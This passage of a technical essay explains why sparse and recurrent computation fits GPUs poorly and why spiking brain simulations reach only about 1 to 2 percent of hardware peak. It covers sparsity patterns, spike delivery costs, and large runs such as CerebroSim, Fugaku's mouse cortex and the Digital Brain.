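Attention also has an advantage that does not depend on the hardware. In a recurrent network, information from the first token can affect how the network processes the last token only if it persists through every update in between, while attention connects the two tokens directly. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) explains that this long chain of updates makes training difficult, because the correction signal must pass back through it and tends to fade away or grow out of control. In the paper's experiments, conventionally trained recurrent networks struggled with long sequences even when they only had to retrieve one item.

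*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) comes close to repeating the comparison without recurrent networks' hardware disadvantage. Its method treats all the updates as one system of equations whose unknowns are the summaries at every position. The program guesses all the summaries, replaces f with a linear approximation around each guess, solves the resulting linear system and repeats the process from the solution. Three rounds were enough. Linear updates can be merged in pairs, and the results merged in pairs again, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten merging steps instead of 1,024 updates in order. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as step-by-step updating.

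Danieli and colleagues used their method to train two recurrent language models of about seven billion weights. These reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Mamba2, a network whose updates are linear and therefore easy to run in parallel, reached 8.62. The transformer evidently did not owe its success to better predictions at equal size, which supports Hooker's argument. The comparison is not quite clean, because the recurrent models also used some layers from Mamba that the transformer lacked. Danieli and colleagues also made recurrent networks competitive on GPUs by making them more regular. Normally, each number in a recurrent network's summary depends on all the numbers in the previous summary, but in their models it depends on only one or two, a simplification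 they needed to keep the computation manageable.

### Deleting weights

Trained networks contain many unnecessary weights. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) cites a network that kept its accuracy with only one in 13 of its weights. But the paper also reports that removing weights at scattered positions barely speeds a network up, and sometimes slows it down, even when 95% of the weights are gone.

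Deleting 95% of a network's weights cuts the arithmetic to a twentieth. But the surviving weights no longer form the solid blocks that tensor cores multiply, so the program must either multiply all the zeros too or move the work to the GPU's ordinary units. On an H100, those units run at about a sixteenth of the tensor cores' speed, according to figures in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A twentieth of the work therefore takes about four-fifths of the original time, not counting any extra time for memory access. The program must also store the position of each surviving weight, which can take twice as much space as an 8-bit weight, and fetch inputs from scattered addresses. In the paper's tests, the ordinary units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights remained.

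Better software helps somewhat. In *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning*, Gale, Zaharia and colleagues (2020) wrote routines for scattered weights that were faster than dense multiplication in one recurrent layer once 71% of the weights were zero. NVIDIA's library needed about 98% zeros to be faster. Complete networks ran 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as their dense versions. These tests used 32-bit numbers on an older GPU whose tensor cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so the dense versions couldn't use those faster units either.

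Deleting scattered weights helps more when a network processes a single input. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed, as the roofline rule predicts, and each deleted weight is one fewer to read. *MACKO* (2025) reports speedups of 1.2 to 1.5 times with half the weights deleted. The theoretical limit for its method is 1.6 times rather than 2, because the program still has to read the positions of the remaining weights.

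NVIDIA's solution was to require at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. The chip stores the other two weights, each with a two-bit label for its position, which shrinks four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36. Every group takes up the same space, so all the addresses are fixed in advance and the tensor cores can skip the zeros. Mishra and colleagues measured speedups of nearly two on large matrices, and many networks regained their accuracy after a second round of training. Deleting whole blocks of weights also preserves most of the speed, but it reduces accuracy more unless the layers are made larger.

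Hooker predicted that new chips or specialised programs would soon remove the obstacle to deleting scattered weights. Programs have reduced it, but the sparse tensor cores in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still require weights to be deleted in a fixed pattern. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that no chip could remove the obstacle entirely. A chip for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry each weight to its own arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense design can use for more units. If so, regular networks have a physical advantage, and their success is not just a result of the video game market happening to favour chips that suit them.

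### Sparsity that fits the chip

Developers of recent models save work by skipping weights in blocks, each large enough for the GPU to handle efficiently. In a mixture of experts, each block is an entire sub-network made of dense matrices. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, describe this as the standard way leading laboratories make such layers sparse. Kimi-K2.5, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which skips 97% of them while still using the tensor cores, though small experts can leave those cores underused. *TileQ* (2026) reaches over 60% of peak speed by merging many small multiplications in the expert layers into one large one.

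Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, went further and deleted half the weights inside the experts, in a fixed pattern of four out of every eight. This pattern doubles the peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The multiplications ran up to 1.65 times as fast, but the whole system served only 1.18 times as much text. After the deletion, the Kimi-K2.5 model kept 96% of its original accuracy, compared with 99% when they shortened its weights to four bits without deleting any.

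Attention can be sparse as well, since a token usually needs information from only a few others. In *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), each token attends to 16 selected blocks of 64 tokens, the latest 512 tokens and short summaries of the rest. Blocks let the GPU read neighbouring data, and the neighbours of an important token are often important too, because attention scores tend to cluster. On a text of 65,536 tokens, this ran 9 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass of training and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. A model with 27 billion weights trained this way scored slightly higher on general tests than one with full attention.

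Blocks can reduce accuracy on longer texts. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) compares blocks of 8, 16 and 64 tokens while keeping the number of selected tokens the same. All three sizes work equally well on short texts, but as the text grows, accuracy falls earlier with larger blocks, because a summary of 64 tokens can hide the one that matters. The whole model also speeds up less than its attention layers do. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the attention layers of two models processed very long prompts about four times as fast, while the complete models were 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast.

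Joshi and colleagues dispute that tokens must be read in blocks. Their program picks individual tokens in a highly irregular pattern, and an H100 runs attention up to ten times as fast when it reads one token in 50. This works because each token's data are stored in an unbroken run. A run of 128 16-bit numbers fills eight whole 32-byte memory blocks, so reading it wastes no bandwidth. The GPU therefore needs regularity within each piece it fetches, but the pieces can be anywhere in memory. The speedup is still at most a fifth of what the fiftyfold reduction in tokens would suggest. The accuracy tests also mostly chose tokens by first scoring every one, an ideal selection that a practical program would have to approximate.

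### Common principles on different hardware

According to a rival account, hardware shaped today's networks, but the methods that succeeded were not arbitrary, because brains and artificial networks share the same basic principles. Both are large, flexible networks that learn from a lot of data, mainly by predicting what comes next. In this view, successful methods adapt these principles to the available hardware, and most of the differences between a brain and a language model come from their hardware.

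A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and must fit inside a skull and learn from a single stream of experience. Sparse connections and infrequent spikes save energy, and passing signals repeatedly through the same cells saves space. A GPU has far more power, but it works best on dense matrices, and its memory is slow compared with its arithmetic. Developers therefore stack many dense layers, train them on large batches and by default let each token attend to all the earlier ones. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* similarly contrasts transformers, which store their whole history, with human brains, which keep a compressed memory as recurrent networks do.

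The history of these designs gives this account some support. Convolution suits images as well as chips, and block attention suits the way attention scores cluster as well as memory. In the comparison by Danieli and colleagues, different designs came within about 11% of one another in perplexity, so several architectures seem able to work well once developers can train them at scale. But all of these are artificial networks trained by backpropagation, so their similarity does not show that brains work on the same principles. Hooker points out that brains learn through local adjustments, need far fewer labelled examples and are better at retaining old skills while learning new ones. She concludes that a very different approach might also succeed. Nobody has yet built such a system comparable to today's best models, but that could be because the approach is worse or because no existing chip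 suits it.

On either account, dense layers are at least partly an adaptation to GPUs, so their success is not evidence that brain activity has a regular form. The pruning results also support this conclusion, since a network that keeps its accuracy with one weight in 13 did not need a dense matrix for its task.

The accounts differ over whether artificial networks could substitute for brains. If the two share the same principles, a regular network might match a brain's abilities without simulating its neurons, and could run efficiently on GPUs. If today's networks succeeded mainly because they suit GPUs, they may lack something that brains have, and some abilities might require computation that is less regular.

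## What in the working of a brain resists the same treatment?

A GPU comes close to its peak speed when a program follows steps fixed in advance and uses each number many times. In a brain, signals are rare, their routes are close to random, and a synapse acts only when the neuron that sends signals through it fires. A simulator that follows these signals must fetch a lot of scattered data to do very little arithmetic.

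### How a brain differs from a layer

A synapse stores its weight and applies it in the same place, so no weight has to travel to a processor, and all of a brain's synapses can act at once. A GPU has to fetch its weights from main memory, and makes up for this by using each weight for many inputs at a time.

A brain uses each weight much less often than an artificial neural network does. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, put the usual firing rate at one or a few spikes per second, although a neuron's voltage changes over milliseconds. If a neuron fires three times per second and the simulator takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the neuron fires in only about one step in 3,300. Each spike uses each of the neuron's synapses once, on one target. Synapses also do not share weights, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same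 filter at many positions in an image.

The wiring is also hard to predict. Two cortical neurons less than a millimetre apart have about a 10% chance of being connected, and the chance falls quickly with distance. Yet about half of a neuron's outgoing connections go to distant neurons. A typical neuron has thousands of targets, and no simple formula gives their positions.

Each connection has its own delay, from less than 0.1 milliseconds to more than 10, depending on how far the spike travels. One spike therefore reaches its targets at many different times, whereas the outputs of an artificial layer are all treated as simultaneous.

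Neurons also come in different types. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the human brain that runs on GPUs. It notes that the brain has hundreds of functional regions, which differ in their types of neurons and synapses and in the number of connections per neuron. A GPU can apply one instruction to many neurons only if they follow the same equations.

Finally, a brain learns continuously from a single stream of experience. A program that trains an artificial network keeps the weights fixed while it processes a batch, then applies one correction for the whole batch. In a brain, activity at one moment can change a synapse that affects activity at the next. Researchers could create a batch by simulating many copies of a brain. But the neurons in each copy would fire at different times, and if the copies learned from different inputs, their weights would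 soon differ too.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) cites estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one synaptic event in living tissue. At those rates, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and one spike per neuron per second would use between 2 and 76 watts on synaptic events, a range that includes the brain's 20 watts.

### A standard test model

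The cortical microcircuit model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014 is small enough that we can work out all of these quantities. The first section gave round figures for this model, which represents one square millimetre of cortex. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures of 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron.

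The model uses only leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with current-based synapses. They form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four cortical layers. Spikes from excitatory neurons raise the voltage of their targets, and spikes from inhibitory neurons lower it. The model connects neurons at random, with probabilities that depend on the populations of the two neurons and come from measurements in rats and cats. It draws the delays from a bell curve cut off at 0.1 milliseconds, and the synaptic weights never change.

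Senk and colleagues explain that the model became a standard benchmark partly because it has the natural number of synapses, so researchers don't have to worry about the effects of shrinking a network. The model is also unusually dense. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes its density as an upper bound, because in any larger network each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others.

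The neurons fire 3.2 times per second on average. In a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire, and their spikes cause about 96,000 synaptic events. This rate agrees with the 9.6 billion events that Senk and colleagues counted in ten simulated seconds.

### Updating the neurons

A simulator of this kind repeats a cycle in which it updates the neurons, exchanges the new spikes between processors, and delivers them to their targets.

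The update is the most regular phase. For a neuron with voltage V and synaptic current I, the program can calculate

V_new = aV + bI + c

I_new = dI + input

where a, b, c and d are constants that it works out before the simulation starts. Together, the two lines take six operations, after which the program compares the voltage with the threshold. Every neuron of the same type goes through the same steps, and the program can store their values side by side. A GPU handles this much as it handles the step that replaces negative numbers with zero in an artificial network.

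However, the update involves little data reuse. If each value takes four bytes, the program moves 20 bytes to read V, I and the input and write back V and I. It performs six operations, or 0.3 FLOP per byte. Only a small model's values can stay in on-chip memory from one step to the next.

The problem with a small model is instead that each step contains hardly any work. Updating all 77,169 neurons takes less than half a million FLOP, which the ordinary arithmetic units of an H100 could do in about seven nanoseconds at peak speed. With one thread per neuron, the model would fill less than a third of the chip's places for threads. The GPU cannot process many steps together, because a spike in one step can affect other neurons in the next. GeNN, a widely used GPU simulator, starts four subprograms in every step of the microcircuit. Senk and colleagues cite a measurement of at least 2.5 microseconds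 for each start on an older NVIDIA machine. At that rate, the four starts would take at least ten microseconds, more than a thousand times as long as the arithmetic in the update.

### Exchanging the spikes

If a model runs on several processors, they must exchange data on which neurons have fired. No spike takes effect before the shortest delay in the network has passed, so one exchange per shortest delay is enough. In the test network of Pronold and colleagues, every delay is 1.5 milliseconds, so the processors can run 15 steps between exchanges. In the microcircuit, the shortest delay is a single step, so they must exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second.

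The messages are short because they mostly list the numbers of the neurons that fired. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computers, each running 16 processes (running programs with their own memory). On average, each process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of about four to eight kilobytes. If a link needs eight kilobytes, a 357-byte message uses about 4% of its capacity.

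The traffic is also uneven. Messages range from 0 to 53,320 bytes, depending on which neurons fire, and some regions of the brain fire more and have more connections than others. Standard communication software works best when processes exchange data in a fixed pattern, as they do when training a dense network. To use this software, a simulator may have to send every spike to every process and have each process discard the spikes it does not need.

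### Delivering the spikes

Each process now has a list of spikes and must apply them to its own neurons. For each spike, the program does the following:

1. It looks up the sender in an index, which shows where the list of the sender's synapses begins.
2. It reads the target, weight and delay of each synapse on the list.
3. It goes to the target's buffer, which has one slot for each coming time step, counts forward by the delay, and adds the weight to that slot.

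If a spike arrives at step 100 with a delay of 15 steps, the program adds the weight to the slot for step 115. When the simulation reaches that step, the update phase reads the slot as the neuron's input and clears it. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) instead describes a program that stores the spikes themselves and delivers each one to a group of connections when the spike's age matches the group's delay.

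The synapses of one sender can be stored next to each other in memory, so the second step reads a continuous stretch. The third step has to jump from target to target. Reordering the neurons in memory would not fix this, because each neuron receives spikes from thousands of senders and can't be stored next to all their other targets. The jumps from one sender's list of synapses to another's are also unpredictable, because they depend on which neurons fire. Pronold and colleagues describe the resulting pattern of memory access as practically random.

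A synaptic event also involves very little arithmetic. If the weight and the number of the target take up four bytes each, the program reads eight bytes. Counting one multiplication and one addition, as for an artificial neuron, gives two FLOP, or 0.25 FLOP per byte. This estimate is too high, because a spike is either present or absent, which leaves nothing to multiply, and because the program moves more than eight bytes. The delay takes up at least one more byte, and reading the slot and writing it back adds eight. One addition for 17 bytes comes to about 0.06 FLOP per byte. If the slots are in a GPU's main memory, the chip has to fetch and return a whole 32-byte block to change four bytes, which lowers the figure to about 0.014.

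Tensor cores can't perform scattered additions, and the ordinary units of an H100 need 20 FLOP per byte to stay busy. By the roofline rule, spike delivery can therefore use at most 1.25% of the ordinary units' peak on the generous estimate and 0.07% on the strictest. The 0.07% limit applies only to larger models, because the microcircuit's buffers fit in the H100's shared cache, although its synapses do not. With 60 slots per neuron, the buffers take up about 19 megabytes.

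Programmers can shrink the data somewhat. Schöfmann and colleagues store a synapse in seven bytes by numbering the targets within small groups. But they could not speed up the additions with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several neighbouring numbers, because the targets are not next to each other in memory. They ran the microcircuit on Graphcore's IPUs, processors that give each core its own fast memory, and spike delivery was still the slowest phase, while updating the neurons was the fastest. Lu and colleagues found that their GPUs ran far below their theoretical speed. They attribute this to the sparsity of spikes, which prevents neighbouring threads from reading neighbouring addresses.

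### Write conflicts and uneven work

Many threads deliver spikes at the same time, and two of them may need to add to the same slot. Suppose the slot contains 5, and one thread has to add 2 and another has to add 3. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, one writes 7 and the other writes 8. The later write erases the earlier one, so the slot ends up with 7 or 8 instead of 10.

Matrix multiplication avoids such conflicts because each tile of the output belongs to one block of threads. In a brain simulation, where conflicts occur depends on the wiring and on which neurons fire together. Feng and colleagues point out that conflicts happen only occasionally, but a program must guard against them at every addition. It can make the threads take turns at each slot, which takes time. It can give each thread its own copy of the buffers and add up the copies afterwards, which uses more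 memory. Or it can assign each target neuron to a single thread, but then every thread has to search all the incoming spikes for those that reach its neurons.

The work is also hard to divide evenly among GPUs. Lu and colleagues built their model from brain scans, which divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. The cube with the most outgoing connections had up to 35 times as many as the one with the fewest. All the GPUs must finish a step before any can begin the next, so each step takes as long as the slowest GPU needs.

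Random variation causes imbalance between threads even when all neurons have the same firing rate and number of connections. Schöfmann and colleagues spread the microcircuit over 35,328 threads, so each thread handles an average of only 2.7 synaptic events per step. They estimated by random simulation that the busiest thread would handle 4.4 times the average if the program scattered synapses over all the threads, and up to 14 times under some of their groupings. Even at 4.4 times, the average thread would spend more than three-quarters of the delivery phase waiting for the busiest one.

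Simulators often assign neurons to processors in turn, so that each processor gets a mixture of active and quiet ones. This balances the load but increases the traffic between processors. *OACM* (2026), a paper on communication in large simulations, criticizes this method for ignoring that connections within a brain area are orders of magnitude denser than those between areas. Keeping an area's neurons together would reduce long-distance messages, but a processor with a very active area would then have more work than the rest.

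### Multiplying by the whole matrix

A programmer could try to avoid these problems by treating the brain as one large artificial layer. A matrix would hold a weight for every possible pair of neurons, with zeros for pairs that have no synapse. A vector of zeros and ones would record which neurons had fired. Multiplying the matrix by this vector would deliver all the spikes at once, with no lists to look up and no write conflicts.

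The table shows this calculation for the microcircuit and for a human brain, assuming 16-bit weights and a simulation that runs in real time with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The last row also assumes that neurons fire 3.2 spikes per second each in the microcircuit and one per second each in the human brain.

| | Microcircuit | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 77,169 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Synapses | 3 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
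| Matrix entries | 6 × 10⁹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |
| Entries per synapse | 20 | 74 million |
| Size of the matrix | 12 GB | 1.5 × 10²² bytes |
| FLOP/s for the full multiplication | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Additions per second for the spikes alone | 9.6 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

The method is infeasible for a human brain because the matrix would fill the memory of about 185 billion H100s, even though only one in 74 million of its entries would be nonzero.

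The microcircuit is a closer case. Its 300 million synapses amount to 5% of the possible pairs of neurons. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) explains that the model sometimes places several synapses between the same two neurons, so the share of non-zero entries in the matrix is slightly lower. The matrix fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and the multiplication needs about 12% of the tensor cores' peak speed.

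But the GPU would have to read all 12 gigabytes again in each step, or 119 terabytes per second. The H100 can read only 3.35 terabytes per second, so the simulation would run about 36 times slower than real time. An artificial network's layer is slowed in the same way when it processes only one input at a time. A longer minimum delay would help, because the GPU could then process several steps as a batch. If no delay were shorter than 1.5 milliseconds, the GPU could read the weights once for every 15 steps, and the simulation would run only 2.4 times slower than real time.

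The matrix doesn't store the delays, either. One solution is to use a separate matrix for each possible delay. Schöfmann and colleagues allow for 60 delays, so the matrices would need about 715 gigabytes, the memory of nine H100s.

The microcircuit's sparse wiring alone would not rule out a dense matrix, because dense multiplication remained faster in the pruning tests described earlier until fewer than 1% of the weights were left. Inactive neurons account for more of the waste. Only about one neuron in 3,100 fires in a given step, and the full multiplication processes some 62,000 matrix entries for every one that a spike uses.

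The GPU could skip every column except those of the 25 neurons that have fired. It would then read 3.8 megabytes per step, which takes about a microsecond at full bandwidth. But the program would be event-driven again, choosing its memory addresses according to the spikes, and 95% of what it read would still be zeros. The proportion of zeros also rises as the network grows. In a human brain, each column would contain 86 billion entries for about 1,200 synapses. Dividing the matrix by region would remove many empty areas, but even among close neighbours in the cortex, about nine in ten pairs of neurons have no connection.

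### Which resource limits which model?

The balance between regular and irregular work depends on the neuron model. Cremonesi and Schürmann compared the three published models from the first section. They divided each simulation into parts, such as updating ion channels or delivering spikes, and counted the operations and data each part needs. They used these counts and the principle of the roofline rule to predict each part's running time on an 18-core Intel processor. For spike delivery, they assumed the worst case, in which every jump to a new synapse brings in a 64-byte block from main memory. They checked the predictions against test runs on the same kind of processor.

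| Model | What takes most of the time | Main limit | Neurons in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron, current-based synapses | Spike delivery | Waiting for memory, then bandwidth | 52,000 |
| Point neuron, conductance-based synapses | Synapse equations at every step | Bandwidth | 790 |
| Detailed neuron, conductance-based synapses | Channel and synapse equations at every step | Bandwidth for about 60% of the time | 3.9 |

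How soon a model used up the memory bandwidth depended more on how it treated synapses than on how it represented the neuron's shape. The two models with conductance-based synapses reached the limit with a similar number of cores, although one represents a neuron as a point and the other as a branching tree. The model with current-based synapses needed slightly more cores to reach it. That model was slowed because each core spent much of its time waiting for scattered data.

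The figures in the last column assume that the simulator computes several time steps for one neuron before moving to the next, which keeps the neuron's data in the processor's cache. It can do this only until the shortest delay has passed, because spikes from other neurons may then arrive. This method raised the predicted number of neurons from 16,000 to 52,000 for the simplest model and from 1.7 to 3.9 for the detailed one. It did not change the number for the conductance-based point neuron, because that model's shortest delay is a single step.

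Simulating detailed neurons is in some ways more regular work than simulating simple ones. Nearly all the arithmetic goes into equations for channels and synapses, which the program must solve at every step whether or not a spike arrives. The data it needs are therefore predictable, and it can use vector instructions to process many similar channels together. In the predictions, a higher firing rate hardly affected the detailed model, while the time for the point neurons grew in proportion to the rate once synaptic activity was high. From the last row of the table to the first, simplifying the neurons cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 37,000, but most of the remaining time goes into irregular work.

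Although the detailed model is regular, it does not reuse data much. It performs only 0.27 FLOP per byte, even less than a language model generating text for one user. Its neurons also differ in shape and size, so some take longer to simulate than others. This imbalance is milder than the kind spikes cause, because programmers know the shapes before the simulation starts and can plan for them.

Cremonesi and Schürmann also predicted that all three models would run seven to nine times as fast on a GPU-like chip as on the Intel processor. The simplest model would still spend much of its time waiting for scattered data. These estimates are rough because the researchers used the Intel processor's values for some of the chip's properties, including its memory delays.

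### Can a program hide the wait for memory?

Processors normally shorten the wait for data by prefetching, or loading data into the cache before the program needs them. Cremonesi and Schürmann assumed that this would be largely ineffective for spike delivery, because nobody can predict which synapses will be active. Pronold and colleagues tested the assumption in NEST, a widely used simulator for conventional processors.

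The order of future spikes is unpredictable, but once a process has received a list of spikes, all the addresses it needs are available. NEST used to read one synapse, find the address of the target's buffer, wait for the buffer to arrive and add the weight before moving on to the next synapse. Pronold and colleagues rewrote the program to read 16 synapses, request all 16 buffers and only then perform the additions, which lets the waiting times overlap. They also made it look up the positions and lengths of 16 synapse lists before it starts on any of them.

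They tested the changes on a random network with fixed weights, giving each process 125,000 neurons and 12 threads. The network grew with the number of processes, from 250,000 neurons on two to 128 million on 1,024. On the JURECA supercomputer, looking up the lists in groups cut the running time by more than 40% in large runs, and both changes together cut it by up to 50%, not counting communication. The processor also needed fewer clock ticks per instruction, which confirms that it saved time by waiting less. The rewritten program ran faster despite containing more instructions, so arithmetic had not been the limit.

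The benefit depended on the processor. On a newer machine with up to 90 processes, grouping the lists saved as much as 20%, but prefetching the buffers had no effect or slowed small runs. Pronold and colleagues suspect that the newer chip was already loading the right data. Their results show that Cremonesi and Schürmann were too pessimistic about prefetching, at least on some machines, but prefetching only hides the delays and does not reduce the amount of data the program has to move.

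It also did not stop delivery from slowing down as the network grew. In the original program, delivery took 4.5 times as long with 1,024 processes as with two, although each process had the same number of neurons. With these changes and an earlier improvement in how the threads share out the spikes, it still took 3.3 times as long, because the lists become shorter as the network grows. With 24 threads, a neuron with 10,000 targets has more than 400 on each thread, and the program can read those synapses in one continuous stretch. With 12,288 threads, the neuron has fewer than one target per thread on average, so almost every synaptic event requires a jump to a new list as well as to a new target.

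Learning would add work to this phase. Whenever a spike passes through a synapse, the program may also have to look up the target's voltage or recent spikes, which are as scattered in memory as the buffers. Cremonesi and Schürmann expect learning to make little difference to simulations of detailed neurons, where spike delivery is a small part of the total, but to worsen the memory problem of the simplest model. The microcircuit and the networks of Pronold and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues have fixed weights, so their running times do not include this work.

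## How much speed do the largest brain simulations lose?

Delivering a spike takes much more memory traffic than arithmetic, so by the roofline rule, a supercomputer simulating a brain should leave nearly all its arithmetic units idle. The largest runs match this prediction. Utilisation and slowdown factor are the two measures used here to describe such a run. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of activity. A run with very low utilisation can still be fairly fast if its model needs little arithmetic.

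### A human-sized network on LineShine

The largest simulation so far is CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues ran in 2026 on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses with fixed weights. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into small blocks and used scans to estimate how much grey matter each block contains and how strongly nerve fibres link it to the others. They assigned 16 billion neurons to the cortex and 70 billion to the rest of the brain.

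LineShine uses conventional processors with many cores instead of GPUs. The simulation occupied 18,432 of its 22,680 nodes, which are the separate computers that make up the machine. Each node can do up to 120.6 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, and the program sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. Its utilisation was therefore

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹²) = 0.011, or 1.1%

Most of the loss must arise inside the nodes, not in communication between them. Feng and colleagues also ran a smaller model on 144 nodes, with the same amount of work for each node, and reached 0.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1.2% of those nodes' peak. Using 128 times as many nodes reduced the speed per node by only about 9%. CerebroSim's messages are far too short to use the network links at full speed, but the reduction was small partly because the program combines them and sends them while the processors are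 calculating.

Communication slows a simulation more when each node has less to compute. Running a model of half the brain on 9,216 nodes instead of 2,304 gave 93% of the ideal speedup. At 18,432 nodes the figure fell to 71%, because the calculations finished before the nodes had finished exchanging spikes.

Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain activity the run covered, so its slowdown factor is unknown. The operation count gives only a wide range. At the sustained speed, the run performed about 820 million FLOP per neuron. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted 230,000 FLOP per simulated second for a simple point neuron, and at that rate the run would have covered an hour of activity, faster than real time. They counted 17 million for one with conductance-based synapses, and at that rate it would have covered 48 seconds, for a slowdown factor of about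 60.

### A detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku

Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues simulated a much smaller piece of brain in much greater detail. In November 2025 they presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Co-author Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. Arkhipov said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are smaller.

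Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for this simulation, on 145,728 nodes. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes in all, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), and a theoretical peak of about 537 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The simulation's nodes account for 492 × 10¹⁵ of that, so utilisation was 1.5%. GeekWire gives Fugaku's speed in a standard benchmark as 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Measured against the same nodes' share of that speed, utilisation would be 1.8%.

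If the program did the same operations at peak speed, it would run about 67 times as fast and finish a simulated second in roughly half a second. Fugaku therefore has enough arithmetic units to run this mouse cortex in real time, but the program leaves them idle most of the time.

One likely reason for the lost speed is low reuse of data, since Cremonesi and Schürmann found only 0.27 FLOP per byte for a detailed neuron. Another is that each core has very few neurons. A node has about 62 neurons and 48 cores, which is an average of 1.3 neurons per core. If the program assigns whole neurons to cores, some cores have one neuron and others have two, and the cores with one must wait for the cores with two. Adding nodes would hardly help unless the program could divide a single neuron among several cores.

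A larger model would not have this problem, but it would take longer to run. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Each node would then have about 38,000 neurons, about 600 times as many as in the mouse simulation. If the run time grew in proportion to the number of neurons per node, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take more than five hours.

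### The Digital Brain

Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, were the first to run a network with as many neurons as a human brain on GPUs. Their model, which they now call the Digital Brain, has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They ran it on 14,012 GPUs, and the time depended on how often the neurons fired:

- 65 seconds per simulated second at an average of 7 spikes per second
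- 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second
- 118.8 seconds at 30 spikes per second

So the simulation took less than twice as long to process more than four times as many spikes. If the three run times rise roughly linearly with the firing rate, about 50 of the 65 seconds at the lowest rate would remain even if no neuron fired. That fits the model's conductance-based synapses, which require computation at every step, although the time also includes waiting and communication.

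The GPUs have a combined peak of 126 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 9 trillion each. Lu and colleagues do not give an overall utilisation, but they measured the speed of each phase. Each GPU reached 150 billion FLOP/s while calculating the synaptic currents, which is 1.7% of its peak, and about 50 billion, or 0.6%, while updating the voltages. While adding up incoming spikes, it reached only 2 to 5 billion, or 0.02% to 0.05%. Overall utilisation must therefore be below 1.7%.

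These GPUs can move one terabyte per second to or from memory. At the previous section's strictest estimate for delivering spikes, 0.014 FLOP per byte, that would allow 14 billion FLOP/s. The measured speed was at most about a third of that, so in this phase the program probably fell well short of both the memory limit and the arithmetic limit. Lu and colleagues confirm that it fell far short of the theoretical bandwidth. The program also sent spikes between nodes at only 0.8 to 1.4 gigabytes per second, over links that can carry 25.

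The GPUs spent much of the remaining time waiting. In a test at a normal firing rate, the slowest GPU took 1.59 times as long as the average one to finish its calculations, so the average GPU was idle for more than a third of the time. Lu and colleagues also tested an artificial network in which each block of brain tissue connects to only two neighbours. It ran considerably faster than a model with realistic wiring and the same number of neurons and synapses. At least part of the lost speed is therefore due to the brain's irregular wiring rather than the number of cells.

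### NEST on GPU clusters

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a GPU version of the simulator NEST. Unlike the Digital Brain, this version stores information about every synapse. The first test used a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. The model represents each area by one square millimetre of cortex with the natural density of neurons and synapses, for a total of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, with one area on each, the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time.

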